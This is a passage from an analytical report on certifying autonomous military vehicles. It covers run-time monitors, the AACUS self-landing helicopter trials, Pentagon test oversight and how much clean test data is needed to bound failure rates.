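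Costello and Adams report that the participants agreed on this framework and that the National Airworthiness Council's AI working group, which later continued the effort, endorsed it. The agreement is significant because the participants included people who clear aircraft for flight, but it was on a concept, and neither paper reports flight test data. The summit also recommended learning assurance for the network and, despite its starting assumption, allowing for a person to supervise as an extra protection. The task requires little of the judgment that a commanding officer looks for in a pilot, because the network finds an object and people have already decided what the aircraft should do with it.

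### Sensors and safe places

The refuelling aircraft steers by differential GPS for much of the procedure, and its monitor uses the same source to check the aircraft's position. If the GPS position is wrong by several feet, both will be wrong in the same way and the monitor may not detect the error. Costello and Xu list sensor limitations, hardware faults, emergencies and cyber intrusion among the cases that engineers must examine before the system can be cleared for fleet use. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help, particularly against an enemy who can jam satellite navigation.

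The problem is harder at sea. A monitor can easily check that a USV will pass 2 miles from every ship on its list, but it can't protect a fishing boat that the sensors have missed. The USV may need a neural network to recognise the boat in a camera image, and the monitor would then depend on the kind of software it was supposed to guard against.

The monitor also needs a safe response. For the refuelling aircraft, this is to wait behind the tanker in the pre-contact position. But an aircraft low on fuel and far from an airfield can't wait there for long. After several failed attempts, it may have to choose between a riskier approach to the drogue and ditching in the sea. A fixed rule could determine that choice, but someone would have to write it in advance for circumstances that a pilot would normally weigh at the time.

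A ship in traffic may have no equivalent of the pre-contact position. Stopping can put it in the path of another vessel or breach its stand-on duty. In the earlier example, two ships are crossing at right angles, each at 12 knots, on a collision course. If the monitor's safe response is a 60-degree turn to starboard, the closest approach will be half the distance between the ships when the turn begins. To keep 2 miles clear, the monitor must take over while they are at least 4 miles apart, about 14 minutes before the collision, and earlier if the ship is slow to turn.

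That calculation works only if the water to starboard is empty. If a third ship is there, the monitor needs a different manoeuvre, and choosing one means accounting for the collision rules, the other ships' likely movements and the depth of the water. The back-up, which was meant to be simple, then becomes a second collision-avoidance system that is as hard to verify as the first.

### Correcting known errors in advance

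A limit on position allows any wrong answer that stays within the limit. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, studied a stricter method called a safety net, which corrects every answer that engineers know to be wrong. Their example is ACAS X, a family of systems that give advice on avoiding mid-air collisions between aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes.

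A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every input in the table and stored the correct answer wherever a network got it wrong. In use, the system checks these stored answers first and runs the network only if the input is not among them.

For a simplified system that advises turns, the networks were right for 99.65 per cent of inputs on average, and the networks and exceptions together took up less than 5 mebibytes. For one that advises climbs and descents, the networks were right for 97.77 per cent on average, which left roughly 800,000 exceptions. The networks and exceptions took up 223 mebibytes, most of it for the exceptions. Both systems would fit on existing aircraft computers. A less accurate network would make the list of exceptions longer but would not change the combined system's answers, which always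 match the table.

This is a much stronger guarantee than a test score, but it applies only to the points in the table. Between points, the system uses the nearest one, and Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for the whole continuous range to later work. The test systems were much simpler than the real ones. In the version that advises turns, both aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second, and the range of situations for the real system would be about 10,000 times larger.

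More importantly, the method works only if someone already knows the right answer for every input. Engineers had those answers for ACAS X because they were compressing an existing set of decisions. Nobody has a table of every image a camera might take of a drogue, or of every situation a captain might face. A safety net could help a navy fit an approved decision table into a small computer, but it can't provide the right decisions for situations the table leaves out.

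### Limits that stop the mission

A monitor can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from doing its job. If the corridor behind the tanker is too narrow, ordinary turbulence will repeatedly send the aircraft back to the pre-contact position, and it will never refuel. If a USV must turn away from every ship that might come within 3 miles, it may be unable to enter a busy strait. Engineers can widen the limits, but this gives the unverified software more room to make mistakes.

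Spacecraft engineers face the same trade-off. A satellite in trouble can usually enter safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, point out that this effectively stops the mission. Where the design permits, they prefer "filtering", which changes an unsafe command as little as possible, to switching control to a back-up. Filters can also enforce several limits at once, but they need access to the vehicle's low-level controls, which a different supplier may have built.

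Hobbs and colleagues also use a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts when the network is about to perform badly. They tried it on data from a small satellite whose neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite turned too far from the target because the Sun was getting close. The watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

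Six minutes would be enough for an operator to take over or for a machine to switch to a simpler plan. But this was a single scenario, similar to the simulations used to build the watchdog, so it is weak evidence of how the watchdog would perform in unexpected situations. The network also kept the sensor away from the Sun by itself. Hobbs and colleagues left the results for the guardrails, their name for run-time assurance, to a later paper. Their published results therefore support the warning system more than the guardrails, which would have to intervene.

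They still see guardrails as a way to close what they call the "trust gap", in which nobody trusts an autonomous system enough to test it thoroughly, so nobody gathers the evidence that would justify trusting it. With a guardrail in place, testers can let the software operate close to its limits, where its mistakes are most informative. If the software gives a bad command, the guardrail can correct it and the test can continue.

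## How testers judge autonomy: the self-landing helicopter trials

In 2017 and 2018 an experimental helicopter chose its own landing sites and landed on them about 80 times without a safety problem. The senior naval officers who reviewed the results still all agreed that it could not make the decisions they expect of a qualified pilot. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, used the trials to examine whether existing test methods could support a clearance for an aircraft that takes over a pilot's decisions. The helicopter stayed within its programmed limits while landing, so a run-time monitor would not have caught most of what the officers disliked.

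### Who tests, and who sees the results

Developmental and operational testers answer to different parts of the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) how they divide the work. Costello and colleagues describe that division in naval aviation.

| | Developmental test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
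| Purpose | Check the system against its contract | Find out whether ordinary users can do the mission with it |
| Testers | Contractors and government staff, with trained test pilots flying | Government staff, with crews typical of the fleet |
| Type of judgment | Mostly objective | Mainly subjective |
| Pentagon overseer | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
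| Result | A list of deficiencies and a recommendation on whether to start operational test | A finding on whether the system is effective and suitable |

The armed services do the testing themselves. The Navy's operational testers belong to its Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The director's office sets policy, monitors the work and must approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and so can give lawmakers an unwelcome result without going through the service that wants the weapon. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

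NAVAIR's officials, not the testers, decide on the flight clearance. Costello and colleagues describe a simplified path to one with six steps. The Navy defines what the aircraft must do and awards a contract. The contractor checks the software against the contract and simulates the flights. Developmental test comes next, then operational test, and the officials use the results to make their decision. A system can pass developmental test and then fail in its users' hands, which is one reason federal law requires only operational test of the two.

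Developmental testers grade each deficiency they find. A Part 1 deficiency prevents the mission or could cause a major accident, and engineers typically fix it before operational test. A person must work around a Part 2 deficiency, for example by pressing extra buttons, while a Part 3 deficiency is a nuisance.

These grades assume that somebody is operating the aircraft. With nobody in or on the loop to work around Part 2 deficiencies, some could become as serious as Part 1 deficiencies. Testers would need to regrade them before using the list as evidence for an autonomous aircraft.

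### A helicopter that chose where to land

Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft developer, built the autonomous aerial cargo/utility system (AACUS) for the Office of Naval Research to show that a helicopter could resupply Marines by itself. When a Marine asks for supplies, the helicopter flies to the Marine's location, selects a landing site nearby and lands so the Marines can unload it.

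The decision-making software, TALOS, flew aboard a modified UH-1, a helicopter large enough to carry passengers. The FAA gave the aircraft an experimental certificate on the condition that a qualified helicopter aircraft commander be aboard for every flight. The same experimental test pilot filled this role on all the flights, monitoring the software's decisions and taking over when necessary. AACUS therefore had a human on the loop, and Costello and colleagues used the pilot's interventions as evidence of how the system might have performed without one.

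Costello and colleagues analysed only the landings. They used the SWEEP checklist as the clearance envelope. Navy and Marine Corps pilots use it when landing in unprepared places, to check size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. The software could choose any site that passed these checks, but if one failed during the approach, the software had to break off and fly to a holding point.

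| Check | How the software did it | Limit in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Scanned the ground from about 200 feet with lidar, which measures distance by laser | A clear circle with a radius of 10 metres, and another 10 metres to the nearest obstacle |
| Slope | Made a rough estimate, as a pilot would | Less than 3 degrees, although the UH-1 can land on 6 |
| Wind | Compared control inputs with the aircraft's track over the ground, down to 50 feet | The helicopter's own limits |
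| Elevation | Not programmed | Not evaluated |
| Escape route | Planned a path to the holding point before each approach | A safe path had to exist |
| Power | Not programmed | Not evaluated, but every flight had more than 5 per cent to spare |

These margins were wide. The UH-1's rotor blades reach a little over 7 metres from the mast, and the software required nearly three times that distance between the landing point and the nearest obstacle. The contract required the software to detect an 18-inch equipment case, because a helicopter that lands with one skid on an object can roll over. TALOS was stricter and treated anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle.

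### Six scripted flights at Quantico

Costello and colleagues treated six flights at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, as the developmental test. The flights took place between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018, and the test team scripted them to demonstrate the contract's requirements. The team put equipment cases in known positions so that the software had to find a clear space, and drove a golf cart into the landing area during the helicopter's approach. To pass, the system had to make at least 25 autonomous landings with no safety-of-flight issue. It would fail if the safety pilot had to abort any approach because the software had violated a requirement.

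AACUS made 33 landings and met both conditions. It found clear sites in a field of rolling hills and in a mock forward operating base, which was one of the harder places for it. When the golf cart entered the landing area, AACUS broke off the landing and flew the escape route.

The analysis lists four deficiencies. Costello and colleagues graded two of them Part 2:

- The software stopped searching once it had found an acceptable site, even if there was a better one nearby.
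- Its model of the helicopter's performance was inaccurate. On one escape route, the aircraft flew outside the planned path, though safely.

The Part 3 deficiencies concerned landing quality. The software could not detect how a changing cargo load moved the centre of gravity, which may explain why the skids once touched down at different times. In winds of 14 knots gusting to 19, the helicopter hovered and landed safely but inconsistently.

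The safety pilot took over several times, but the results list zero aborted approaches because the software had not violated any requirement. On the first flight, the software chose one site too close to a road and another too close to people, so the pilot disengaged the system and landed somewhere better. On the second flight, the pilot took over to land closer to high-ranking Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter on display. An official who saw only the totals would miss the behaviour that later caused the most concern.

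### Fifteen flights with Marines

The Quantico demonstrations impressed senior Marine officers, who asked for the helicopter to take part in a major exercise at Twentynine Palms, a base in the California desert. It flew 15 times between 29 April and 23 May 2018. The first five flights were preparation, and the other ten supported the exercise. Marines chose the landing zones. Costello and colleagues treated these flights as the operational test, and they judged the software's choices against the safety pilot's opinion instead of against the contract.

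The desert had not been cleared of vegetation, which ranged from tumbleweed to shoulder-high bushes. On the first flight, TALOS assessed four landing zones and found a valid site in only two. The safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed in a zone the software rejected, although this would have taken judgment and close crew coordination. The results table nevertheless records full agreement between pilot and software for that flight.

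Some flights went very well. On 8 May the helicopter delivered supplies to Marines in the field, flying the whole mission autonomously for the first time. Engineers had worried that dust thrown up by the rotor would block the lidar and make the system abort unnecessarily. The dust caused no such trouble, and on 15 May the helicopter landed in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout, in which dust hides the ground from the crew.

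On 14 May the helicopter flew to a dirt runway to deliver supplies and refuel. The Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took control and landed where the Marines wanted. The other six landings that day were autonomous and uneventful.

On another flight, apparently the one on 22 May, Marines needed water and had chosen a place with a lot of foliage. TALOS treated any shrub over 11 inches high as an obstacle, so it could not find a site with enough clear space around it. The safety pilot judged that some of the plants did not matter, took over and landed. A qualified pilot would have known that the rotor's downwash would blow small shrubs and tumbleweeds out of the way.

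The paper's text reports 46 autonomous landings for this phase, but the flights in its table add up to 47. The total also leaves out the landing zones that the software rejected. This omission matters more than the discrepancy, because nobody can calculate from the total how often AACUS succeeded when Marines asked it to land, which is probably the most important number for a supply helicopter.

### The verdict and its limits

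Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who certify helicopter aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that AACUS did not meet their threshold for making decisions now reserved for qualified pilots. The paper does not give the number of officers or describe how they reached this view. Costello and colleagues also consulted certification officials. They concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for the mission and that NAVAIR would not clear it, but they also found that none of its decisions would have created an unsafe condition.

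The trials are weaker evidence than a real test programme would have been. Costello and colleagues applied the labels "developmental test" and "operational test" to existing data from flights that had not been planned as either. They also chose the pass mark of 25 landings after the flights. It was a nominal figure, and the number needed for statistical confidence is a separate question.

The field flights also did not include ordinary users, who are an essential part of operational test. The same experimental test pilot was aboard every flight, and the analysis compared the software with that pilot's opinion. A committee of flight-test experts with access to the data drew the final conclusions. But no second pilot independently assessed the same landing zones, and a more cautious one might have agreed with TALOS about some of the bushes.

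AACUS was also a technology demonstrator that nobody intended to field. Its contract called for a large safety margin, and the software met it. That the software rejected landing sites among shrubs is therefore weak evidence of what autonomous helicopters in general can do, especially since image recognition has improved a great deal since 2018. The trials are better evidence about the test methods. The field flights showed on the first day that the obstacle rule was too strict for a desert, which the scripted flights had not revealed.

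### Is a pilot's judgment the right standard?

AACUS deserved to fail because a naval flight clearance covers the mission as well as the aircraft. A helicopter that always lands safely but cannot bring water to Marines in the desert is not much use to them. The verdict can look unfair, since the helicopter made no unsafe choices and failed for not deciding as a pilot would, but officials could justify it on the mission alone, without a theory of pilot judgment.

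Safety is also a matter of degree. The officers expected a pilot to choose the best landing site available, because extra room gives some protection if something goes wrong. TALOS chose the first site that met its minimum. Either site may be safe for a single landing, but over thousands of landings, choosing the best one should lead to fewer accidents.

"As good as a qualified pilot" is still a poor test because it combines several demands. The shrubs were a problem of perception and of where engineers had set a threshold. The sandbags were a signal that nobody had taught the software to recognise. Landing near the visiting officers required knowing what the flight was for, which no landing check includes. Engineers could address the first two problems by changing the requirements. The third is closer to what commanding officers mean by judgment, but it was the least important to the supply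 mission.

Costello and colleagues recommend that future software compare possible landing sites instead of accepting the first valid one. They also suggest better sensors and a suitable set of training images, so that the software could accept a thin bush but reject a small rock. This would make the helicopter more useful, but AACUS built its safety record by keeping a wide margin around every obstacle. If engineers let it land among bushes, it will have to tell them from rocks, and the landings at Quantico and Twentynine Palms would provide little evidence of how often it gets this wrong.

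Costello and colleagues also generally took the pilot to be right when the pilot and the software disagreed. This was reasonable where the pilot went on to land safely on a site that TALOS had rejected. But the software also landed in dust that would have blinded a crew, and testers who check only whether it matches a pilot cannot credit it for anything it might do better.

Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* describes an alternative, which is to ask whether automating a function, even imperfectly, improves overall safety compared with the available human options. It also points out that pilots vary widely in ability, which makes it hard to decide whose performance a machine should have to match. An average pilot, the weakest pilot who still qualifies and an experimental test pilot would set very different standards, and the trials used the test pilot.

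Comparing overall safety would be fairer in some ways, but a machine could have a better accident rate than pilots on ordinary flights and still do badly in a situation that nobody planned for. The accident rate might not reveal this for years. The officers raised this kind of objection to AACUS.

A test that nobody ran on AACUS could keep the useful part of both standards by measuring safety and usefulness separately. Testers could require the system never to violate its landing limits, then send it and several ordinary fleet crews to the same unprepared sites and count how many missions each completes. Pilots could review the cases where the system and the crews chose differently, without knowing which choices were the system's.

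Aviation has turned a subjective standard into a measurable one before. In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers doubted that they could write objective design standards for how an aircraft should handle, because handling was a matter of what pilots liked. Test pilots now rate it on the standard Cooper-Harper scale. Costello tried to do something similar for situational awareness, an accurate picture of what is around the aircraft. He simulated 729 combinations of errors in a radar and an infrared sensor and derived equations that predict the error in the combined position estimate at 20 and 10 nautical miles. An official could use such a number to set the point at which a machine's sensors are too poor for it to make decisions, although the number does not measure how good those decisions are.

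### Bringing testers in earlier

By the time AACUS reached the desert, nobody could make changes between flights to how it chose a landing point. Costello and colleagues warn that once any system reaches flight test, it is extremely difficult to fix without missing deadlines. They consider it most important to write requirements that let developers program a system to cope with unusual conditions. Testers and users can help with this only if somebody asks them before the contract is signed. For example, a Marine who had marked landing zones could have warned Aurora about the sandbags.

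GAO found that Pentagon policy does not reliably bring testers in that early. It compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for software programmes and urgent purchases reflected these practices reasonably well, but those for major weapons programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely did not. Major programmes and the middle tier together account for most spending on weapons.

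Each programme must set up a team of testers early, but the policies do not specify how early. GAO examined the documents of eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any had used the practices. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until somebody signed the final report, which delayed repairs.

GAO made 13 recommendations and listed all of them as open in March 2026, when the services and the Pentagon were planning to revise their policies at various dates up to January 2028. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require continuing input from users in its test plans, and intends instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test teams. This refusal is significant for autonomous systems because users know the informal practices that a specification leaves out.

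A proposed Pentagon concept called "Test and Evaluation as a Continuum" would suit autonomy better than the present arrangement. Testing would begin once the military identified a need, and requirements would gradually change from fixed performance figures to desired "system behaviors". For example, a helicopter might be required to land wherever a trained crew safely could, rather than to meet a figure such as 10 metres of clear space. The concept was not in policy when GAO reported, and someone would still have to decide how to score the behaviour.

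For ships, GAO has separately recommended that the Navy make a cohesive plan for investing in the digital infrastructure it needs for operational testing. Simulations could expose a USV to far more traffic than a sea trial can, if testers trust the models.

Testers now have guidance from the Department of Defense written for these systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for emergent behaviour and for "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and deals directly with the removal of human operators.

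Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre. GAO notes that guidance is generally not binding, so a programme manager who is short of time can choose not to follow a guidebook.

The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising their performance measures together, because a system with good technical scores may not perform well on operations. For example, AACUS failed to deliver the water because its lidar detected obstacles as the contract required.

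### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that wrote it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and to get weapons to the forces faster.

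The office has since regained some posts, and had 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The group that oversees naval warfare programmes fell from 15 positions to six, then rose to eight. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

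The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. The end of contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies as well as policy and strategic initiatives. Testing autonomous systems takes unusual expertise, so these losses could affect that work more than the testing of another version of a familiar aircraft.

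GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify a fielded weapon in which this had happened. The services still run their own operational tests, and former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change could speed up fielding, though with less independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). But AACUS passed its scripted flights and failed in the field. If other autonomous systems follow this pattern, operational testing is the stage that is most important for the Pentagon to protect.

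New systems may also avoid the office's oversight altogether. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some operational testing requirements. A service could therefore buy an uncrewed vessel as a rapid prototype and add it to the fleet without the director's staff examining its tests.

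Outsiders can also see less of the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that members of Congress had demanded an explanation. The removed reports described faults in major weapons, and without them a team building an autonomous boat has less chance of learning from another programme's mistakes.

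### Software that changes after the test

AACUS was relatively easy to test because Costello and colleagues could select flights from a period when software changes no longer affected how it chose a landing site. The December results therefore still applied in May. Testers cannot assume that earlier results will still apply to agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, choosing their own tools and sources of information. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network in June 2026. Agent Network will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders.

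In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could fulfil such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken. Testers assume, for example, that they can define the range of a system's behaviour and inputs, that it will behave similarly when they repeat a test, that its objectives will stay the same and that results for its parts will hold for the whole.

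An agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Small variations also matter more in a long task, because each output becomes the input to the next step. When several agents work together, one may pass an error to another before an operator notices. A tester could follow every required procedure and still have little basis for predicting how the system will behave in service.

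Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave. If the methods mature, it could support narrower claims, such as that the system stays within a defined mission or that its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Some evidence can come only from watching the system in service, so they recommend that approvals have expiry conditions and that a named person or office take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

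Richard and colleagues reviewed methods and supported their review with interviews, but they did not test an agent. They also did not address whether people can supervise these systems effectively. Their advice to define a narrow mission resembles the SWEEP envelope, and AACUS shows the difficulty with this advice. AACUS had a clear envelope, and the helicopter stayed within it when landing, but the Marines' landing zones often fell outside it.

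## How much testing would be enough

AACUS, the self-landing helicopter, made 79 autonomous landings in its two sets of trials without a safety problem. An official clearing such a helicopter needs to know how often it might fail on later landings. A clean record is much weaker evidence of that failure rate than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every landing has the same probability of failure, p, and that no landing affects the next. The probability of n clean landings in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the largest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean run that long. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability:

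p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials, the answer is very close to 3/n. For 79 landings it is about 3.7 per cent, or one failure in 27 landings. AACUS may have been far safer, but a helicopter that failed once in every 27 landings would have had one chance in 20 of completing the same trials without a failure, so the trials don't rule out that failure rate.

| To show a failure probability no higher than | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
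|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

A helicopter making four landings an hour, day and night, would need more than eight years to complete 300,000.

Life-critical software often has to meet a much stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the usual requirement as a chance of failure between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

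Other specialists broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

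### Thirty days without a mechanic

The US Navy has one test for uncrewed vessels with a definite pass mark, and it covers only machinery. The Navy wants its larger uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) to run for 30 days, or 720 hours, with nobody aboard to maintain them. In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee knew of no uncrewed vessel of the planned size that had done this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021). The prototypes had managed two to three days and were about a quarter of the tonnage of the planned large USV.

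The committee proposed running two different engines and two different generators on land for 1,080 hours each. In section 122 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress instead required 720 hours and at least one representative system of each kind. Medium and large USV programmes could not enter formal development until they had passed this test.

A Caterpillar diesel generator in Virginia was the first to complete the run. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023) describes 100 hours of preliminary testing, followed by 720 hours in which nobody could intervene or do maintenance. The Navy concluded that the engine had "sufficient mechanical reliability" for a 30-day voyage.

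One clean run is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the engine fails at a constant rate, 720 failure-free hours show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the mean time between failures is at least 240 hours. An engine with that average would complete a 30-day voyage one time in 20. To show a 90 per cent chance of completing the voyage, the Navy would need 29 clean runs, or nearly 21,000 engine hours. Ten engines running side by side could complete those hours in about three months, so the test would be expensive but feasible, unlike 300,000 helicopter landings.

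By December 2024 six teams had passed, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). Six successful runs of one engine type would show at least a 61 per cent chance of completing a voyage, but the teams tested different models from three manufacturers. The calculation also has to include failed attempts. The sixth test lasted from 19 June to 5 September, much longer than 30 days. Some of that time presumably went on preparation, but we would need to know whether a run had ended early.

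Section 122 of the fiscal 2026 act, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), repealed the earlier section and moved the test from before formal development to before delivery. Each design or construction contract must now require a 720-hour demonstration, on land or at sea. The Secretary of the Navy cannot accept a vessel until certifying to Congress that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, the Navy must hold back at least 10 per cent of contract financing payments to small businesses and 20 per cent of those to other companies.

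The 2026 section is looser than the 2021 act in two ways. It calls for the demonstration on "any of" the propulsion and electrical systems, so testing one may be enough, whereas the 2021 act required both. The 2021 act also required a senior acquisition official to decide the minimum number of vessels and test events needed for operational testing, and the 2026 section has no equivalent requirement.

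### What the 2026 engine approvals cover

Naval News' *US Navy Certifies Rolls-Royce mtu Engines for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports Rolls-Royce's announcement in September 2026 that the Navy had certified two families of its mtu diesel engines for autonomous vessels. The Series 4000 passed two 720-hour tests, and the approval covers up to 4,300 kilowatts of propulsion and 3,000 kilowatts of electrical generation. The tests were probably the two that NAVSEA had listed in 2024, on an 8-cylinder and a 20-cylinder engine. The Series 4000 also includes 12- and 16-cylinder versions.

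On their own, two clean runs would show a mean time between failures of about 480 hours and at least a 22 per cent chance of completing the voyage. The Navy could also draw on these engines' long history in crewed ships. It certified the smaller Series 2000 based on component tests and thousands of hours in the field. This is sensible, although engines in ordinary service normally get maintenance that a USV has to do without.

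Testing at sea adds salt, motion and changing loads. Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026) reports that one company had run its USV propulsion system at sea for more than 1,000 hours. Even with no failures, that would support a mean time between failures of only about 330 hours.

These approvals concern engines, and a ship whose engines run for 30 days without a fault can still hit another vessel. The Navy's July 2025 request for designs for its next USV, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, requires the main version to carry 25 tonnes for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots or more in a specified sea state. The vessel should also avoid collisions, follow the COLREGs and classify other ships by itself, including in poor visibility and when it may not transmit, which would rule out ordinary radar. It should continue its mission safely if it loses contact with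 its controllers. The request gives no acceptable failure rate for any of these autonomous functions.

Congress has not said how much testing would be enough either. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would require the Navy to ensure that uncrewed surface vessels can operate autonomously when communications or satellite positioning fail, and then brief Congress on how well the vessels keep to their safety constraints. The draft does not specify a number of test hours or encounters.

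### Why the sums flatter autonomy

The formula holds only for independent trials, but testers often repeat similar ones. An official learns little more from ten landings on the same dirt runway on the same afternoon than from two or three. AACUS made its 79 landings on 21 flights. If each flight counts as a single trial, the upper bound rises from 3.7 to about 13 per cent.

A clean record also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the testers gathered it. This matters less for an engine, which burns fuel in much the same way on a test bench in Utah as in the North Pacific. But 1,000 hours in empty ocean barely test a collision-avoidance system, because it has almost nothing to do when no other ship is in sight.

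Testing may never produce the encounters that matter most. Suppose the software always mishandles a situation that arises on one voyage in 1,000. Testers who send the vessel on 100 voyages have a 90 per cent chance of never meeting it. They would need about 3,000 voyages for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. A fleet making 1,000 voyages a year would meet it about once a year. Every vessel that did so would make the same mistake, whereas a human crew might work out how to respond.

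A repaired program is a new program, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again from zero. Engineers have tried to use evidence from before a repair through "reliability growth models", which predict the failure rate of the repaired program from the failures of earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose probability of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

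### Getting by with fewer trials

Simulation is the obvious way to shorten testing. A computer that simulates a landing in one second could run 300,000 landings in three and a half days. Simulation saves the most time for a system that acts only occasionally. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show a one-in-a-billion failure probability for a system that receives one input a day, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They expected this to help few real control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

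Collision avoidance may be a better candidate for simulated testing than flight control. The software runs constantly, but a vessel in mid-ocean may meet only a few ships a day, so testers could simulate the encounters and skip the hours between them. A computer can also check compliance with many of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, though it can't check for good seamanship.

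The simulator may be wrong, so the chance of a real failure can be as high as the chance of a simulated failure plus the chance that simulation and reality disagree. If testers replayed all 79 AACUS landings in a simulator and it matched every one, the formula would still give an upper limit of 3.7 per cent for the rate of disagreement. Running another million simulated landings would not reduce that figure. Engineers need some other reason to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics, and they have less reason to trust its camera images or its model of how a tired fishing crew behaves.

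*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a space project in which a robotic arm had to find a safe place to grip a piece of debris and pull it in. The researchers wrote 20 requirements and checked them by formal verification, in simulation and on a physical testbed. The real hardware could not meet some of the requirements that appeared to be met in simulation.

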